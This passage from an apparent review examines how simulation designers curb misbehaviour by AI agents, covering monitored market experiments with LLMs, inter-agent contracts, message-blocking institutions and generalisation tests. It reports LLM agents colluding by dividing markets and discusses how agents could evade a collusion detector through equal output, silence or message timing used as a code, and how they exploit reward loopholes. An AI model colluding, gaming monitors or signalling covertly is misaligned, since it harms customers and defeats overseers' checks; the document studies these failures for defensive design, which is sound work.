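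The researchers ran the market 90 times under each of three sets of rules, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, against themselves and against each other. The first set had no rule against collusion. In the second, the prompt prohibited coordinating output, dividing the market and restricting production. In the third, a separate program watched for suspicious patterns, such as each firm specialising in one product. It could issue a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of a round's profit, and finally a suspension of, for example, five rounds. A firm that spread its production across products again could return to good standing.

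The collusion score runs from 0 (no sign) to 4 (severe) and depends on how much more the firms specialise than competing firms would.

| Rules | Average level of collusion | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 3.10 | 50.0% |
| Ban in the prompt | 3.02 | 44.4% |
| Monitoring and sanctions | 1.82 | 5.6% |

The ban had mixed effects. The average level fell from 3.20 to 2.40 when Grok-4 Fast played itself, but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 for GPT-5 Mini. Sanctions lowered the average level in all six combinations of models.

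The paper's deterrence condition is pS ≥ Δπ, where p is the chance of a sanction during a whole monitoring period, S is the expected loss from sanctions, and Δπ is the extra profit per round from colluding. As written, this seems too weak, because the firms collect the extra profit in every round of the period. With an extra profit of $356 per round, a one-in-two chance of losing $1,000 satisfies the condition, since the expected loss of $500 is more than $356. But over a period of five rounds, each firm would gain 5 × $356 = $1,780, far more than it would expect to lose.

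The size of the fines also matters. Based on the numbers from Lin's experiment, the lowest fine takes $630 from a firm that earns $1,800, so it deters the firm only if the firm expects to be fined in more than 56% of rounds. For the highest fine, about 20% is enough.

The threat alone did not prevent sanctions. The program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and 81 of the 90 runs included at least one sanction. Either the firms kept dividing the market until the program fined them, or the detector also flagged ordinary competition. The researchers set the detector's thresholds to avoid false alarms and accepted that it would miss some collusion early on, but the results don't include a false-alarm rate.

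The fines may not explain the whole improvement, because each firm in the condition with sanctions also read a notice every round that described its status and advised it to spread production over both products. Runs with the same notices but no fines would show how much the fines added.

The published scale also overlaps with what the detector looks for, and it misses another kind of collusion. If both firms make 27.5 units of each product, the price rises to $72.50, higher than when they divide the market, and each firm earns about $1,512, more than by competing. Their collusion level would still be 0, because neither firm specialises. The detector might catch them, since one of its alarms reacts when firms' quantities stay close together. Total profits did fall from about $79,800 to $66,800 under the sanctions, though fines may account for some of that drop. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues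 acknowledge that firms could learn to game fixed thresholds.

### Contracts between learning agents

Agents can also set penalties for each other. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) proposes a method in which one agent offers a contract that any other agent can refuse. If all accept, the program moves reward from one agent to another whenever the contract's conditions apply. The agents can still take any action, but they can't avoid the resulting transfers.

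A simple example is a prisoner's dilemma with a contract that requires a defector to pay 1.5 to a cooperator. If both defect, the payments cancel. The table shows one agent's reward.

| This agent's choice | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, no contract | −1 | −3 |
| Defect, no contract | 0 | −2 |
| Cooperate, with contract | −1 | −1.5 |
| Defect, with contract | −1.5 | −2 |

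Without the contract, each agent does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both get −2. The contract makes cooperating the better choice, so both get −1, which gives each agent a reason to sign. Voluntary gifts don't have this effect, because they leave the game's Nash equilibria unchanged.

Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if every agent can observe the whole state and the agents can choose from a rich enough set of contracts, they maximise their total reward in every subgame-perfect equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing its policy from any state onwards, which rules out empty threats.

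The guarantee covers the agents' total earnings but not how they divide them. Suppose two agents would earn 2 each without a contract and 10 in total with one. The proposer can offer the other agent 2 and keep 8. Letting both agents propose contracts isn't a simple fix, because the guarantee then no longer holds.

In the experiments, groups of two, four and eight agents played five games. One was Cleanup, where apples grow only if somebody removes waste from a river, a job that earns nothing. Under the contracts, the other agents jointly paid up to 0.2 for each piece an agent removed. In the simplest games, ordinary training with contracts greatly increased the total reward. It often fell short in the more complex games, probably because agents had to judge contracts before they had learned how to act under them.

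The researchers therefore first trained agents under randomly chosen contracts, then trained them to propose and accept contracts themselves. In nearly all the complex games, agents trained this way matched or beat a single controller trained to maximise the total reward. The exception was Harvest with two agents, where there was so much room that the agents hardly got in each other's way and did best without contracts. Each result comes from five runs.

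The designer still has to decide what a contract can measure. The researchers wrote each type of contract by hand, so they had to know beforehand that removing waste was what mattered. If agents could also drop waste into the river, one could drop a piece, remove it and collect the payment again. The closed-loop test described earlier would reveal this loophole.

Contracts can also make collusion more stable. In the earlier example from Vending-Bench Arena, two agents earned $20 a day each by selling water at $3, and one could earn $30 by undercutting the other. A contract that moved $15 from the undercutter to its rival would leave the undercutter with only $15, so neither would cut its price. The theorem includes only the rewards of the agents in the game, so it leaves out the effect on customers.

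### Institutions that block illegal messages

A block in the code needs no detector, because the forbidden action never takes effect. Electronic institutions apply this idea to conversations between agents. Esteva, Rodríguez-Aguilar and colleagues (2001), in *On the Formal Specification of Electronic Institutions*, treat such an institution as something a designer can define formally, apart from the agents that will use it. The designer specifies four things:

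- the roles agents can have and the messages they can exchange;
- the scenes, which are separate conversations with their own rules;
- how agents in each role move from one scene to another;
- the obligations they carry with them, such as a debt.

A program between the agents delivers a message only if the sender's role permits it at that point in the scene. Emergence World's limits on where agents could use a tool worked similarly.

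Consider a small fish auction in which the auctioneer names a high price and lowers it until a buyer takes the lot.

| State of the auction | Who may speak | Permitted message | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Auctioneer | "Offer" with a lot and a price | Open |
| Open | Auctioneer | "Lower" with a new price | Open |
| Open | Any buyer with enough money | "Take" | Taken |
| Taken | Auctioneer | "Sold" with the buyer's name | Waiting |

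After winning a lot, a buyer has to pay for it in a separate scene before joining another auction. If one buyer writes "let's take turns" to another, the message matches no row of the table, so the program discards it and the other buyer never sees it. The program also discards "take" from a buyer that can't afford the lot.

The buyers also lose some useful freedom. They can't ask how old the fish is or warn the auctioneer about a mistake unless the designer included a message for it. Rules can also block each other. If the payment scene admitted only buyers without debts, a buyer that owed money for a winning bid could never pay it. A designer can search the protocol for such dead ends before any agent uses it, which is much harder with rules written in ordinary language.

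The institution can check whether a message is allowed, but often can't check whether it is true. If sellers can label a lot of fish "fresh" or "frozen", the program can confirm that "fresh" is a permitted label, but it can check the claim only if the simulation records when each fish was caught. Emergence World's auditors could expose false claims of poverty because a ledger recorded the true balances.

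Buyers can also collude while following the protocol exactly. Suppose one buyer would pay up to 50 for a lot and another up to 40. If they compete, the first buyer can't let the price fall much below 40. If they have agreed outside the auction to take turns, the second buyer stays silent and the first waits until the price reaches the seller's minimum. An institution can't block such an agreement because it controls only the channels that pass through it, and silence is always legal. A buyer could even use the timing of its "take" message as a code.

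### Changing one rule at a time

After closing a loophole, a designer has to find out what else changed. If a new version of a simulation adds a fine for theft and also raises wages, either change could explain a drop in theft. Changing only one rule at a time removes this doubt. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues made such comparisons easier by writing the sanction system into a file and storing a digital fingerprint of the file with each run, so others can check which rules applied.

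This method can miss loopholes that depend on several rules. False pleas in Emergence World, for instance, worked because of the combination of three rules, on death, transfers and messages. A designer who started with none of these rules and tried each one alone would see no reason for false pleas. Starting with all three and removing one at a time would show that each one matters. Testing every combination takes eight versions for three rules and 1,024 for ten, while changing ten rules one at a time takes 11, including the starting version.

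Each version also needs repeated runs. If agents discover an exploit in one run out of ten, designers have about a 35% chance of missing it in ten runs and a less than 5% chance in 29. More actions within one run are a poor substitute because agents in the same world copy each other and retaliate, so one early event can affect everything that follows.

### Unfamiliar partners

A fix that works among agents that trained together may fail when an unfamiliar agent joins them. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) presents more than 80 tests for this problem. Each test combines a "substrate" (a map and its rules) with a "background population" of agents that the tested agents have never encountered. The tested agents can train in the substrate beforehand, but only with each other, and they can't learn during the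 test.

The researchers trained the background agents with separate rewards to produce particular kinds of behaviour. One of them, for example, cleans a river only if other players are cleaning. The collection uses three arrangements:

- Resident: the tested agents are in the majority and meet a few strangers.
- Visitor: the tested agents are in the minority and may have to adapt to the strangers' conventions.
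- Universalisation: copies of a single tested agent fill every place.

Agents often did well in training but poorly in the tests. Some agents with team reward matched self-interested ones in training on a stag hunt and a similar coordination game, but their test scores were closer to random play. They had met only cooperative partners during training, so defectors could exploit them. Agents with team reward also did worse overall, but in a river-cleaning game like the one described above, only they did significantly better than random play.

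The universalisation tests exposed a different weakness in a game about chemical reactions, where one type of agent did well with its training partners but badly with copies of itself. Some of these agents had learned one job and relied on others to do the rest, which is efficient only when all the others are present.

The main score is the average return of the tested agents. It leaves out the strangers' return, so an agent that robbed strangers could score well. Leibo and colleagues suggest measuring that return too. The tests also hold the rules constant, and *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) assumes that agents already know the substrate. A good score therefore shows that agents can handle new partners, but they might still exploit the next version of the rules.

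A contest in 2024 applied the same method to language-model agents. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai et al., 2025) reports that 25 teams entered agents that had to cooperate in situations described in text, such as haggling over fruit, organising a strike or forming an alliance between two villages. All the agents ran on the same model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and the teams wrote only the code around it, which handled tasks such as memory and calculations. The teams could practise on public scenarios, but the organisers judged the agents on 14 new ones.

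The agents averaged 0.426 on a scale from 0, the lowest possible score in a scenario, to 1, the highest. Only five did significantly better than the organisers' "rational agent" baseline. Scores were typically 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The result for discouraging antisocial behaviour matters to designers who hope that agents will police each other.

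Several participants reported much higher scores on the practice scenarios, so Smith and colleagues suspect that agents were tuned too closely to those scenarios. Gemma 2 also sometimes produced irrelevant text. It was a small model even in 2024, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

If designers adjust a fine until one group of agents behaves, it may work only on that group. To reduce this risk, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tried different sanctions in pilot runs, checked the best ones on a second family of models, and finalized the rules before collecting their published results.

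### Whether to close every gap

One objection to these remedies is that closing every gap also removes the behaviour a simulation exists to reveal. If Ray had prevented Tierra's creatures from running each other's code, no parasites would have evolved. A town where the code blocks theft can't show which agents would refrain from stealing. Akkil and colleagues make a similar point about Emergence World, where they wanted to measure whether agents would form a government. They could measure this only if agents could also fail to form one, with visible consequences.

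Designers have good reason to leave open the behaviour under study, but not every other gap. In a study of theft, agents have to be able to steal. But if a bug also let them create credits from nothing, they would have less reason to steal, and a low theft rate would be weak evidence of restraint. Before the run, the designer can decide which actions the study is about, keep those possible and record them, and close the other gaps. When it isn't clear whether a gap matters, running one version with it and one without will help show whether it does.

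Designers who hope to be surprised can't list the surprises beforehand, so they have to leave more loopholes open and judge each one as agents find it. The hide-and-seek researchers did roughly this when they allowed box riding but penalised agents for going too far outside the arena.
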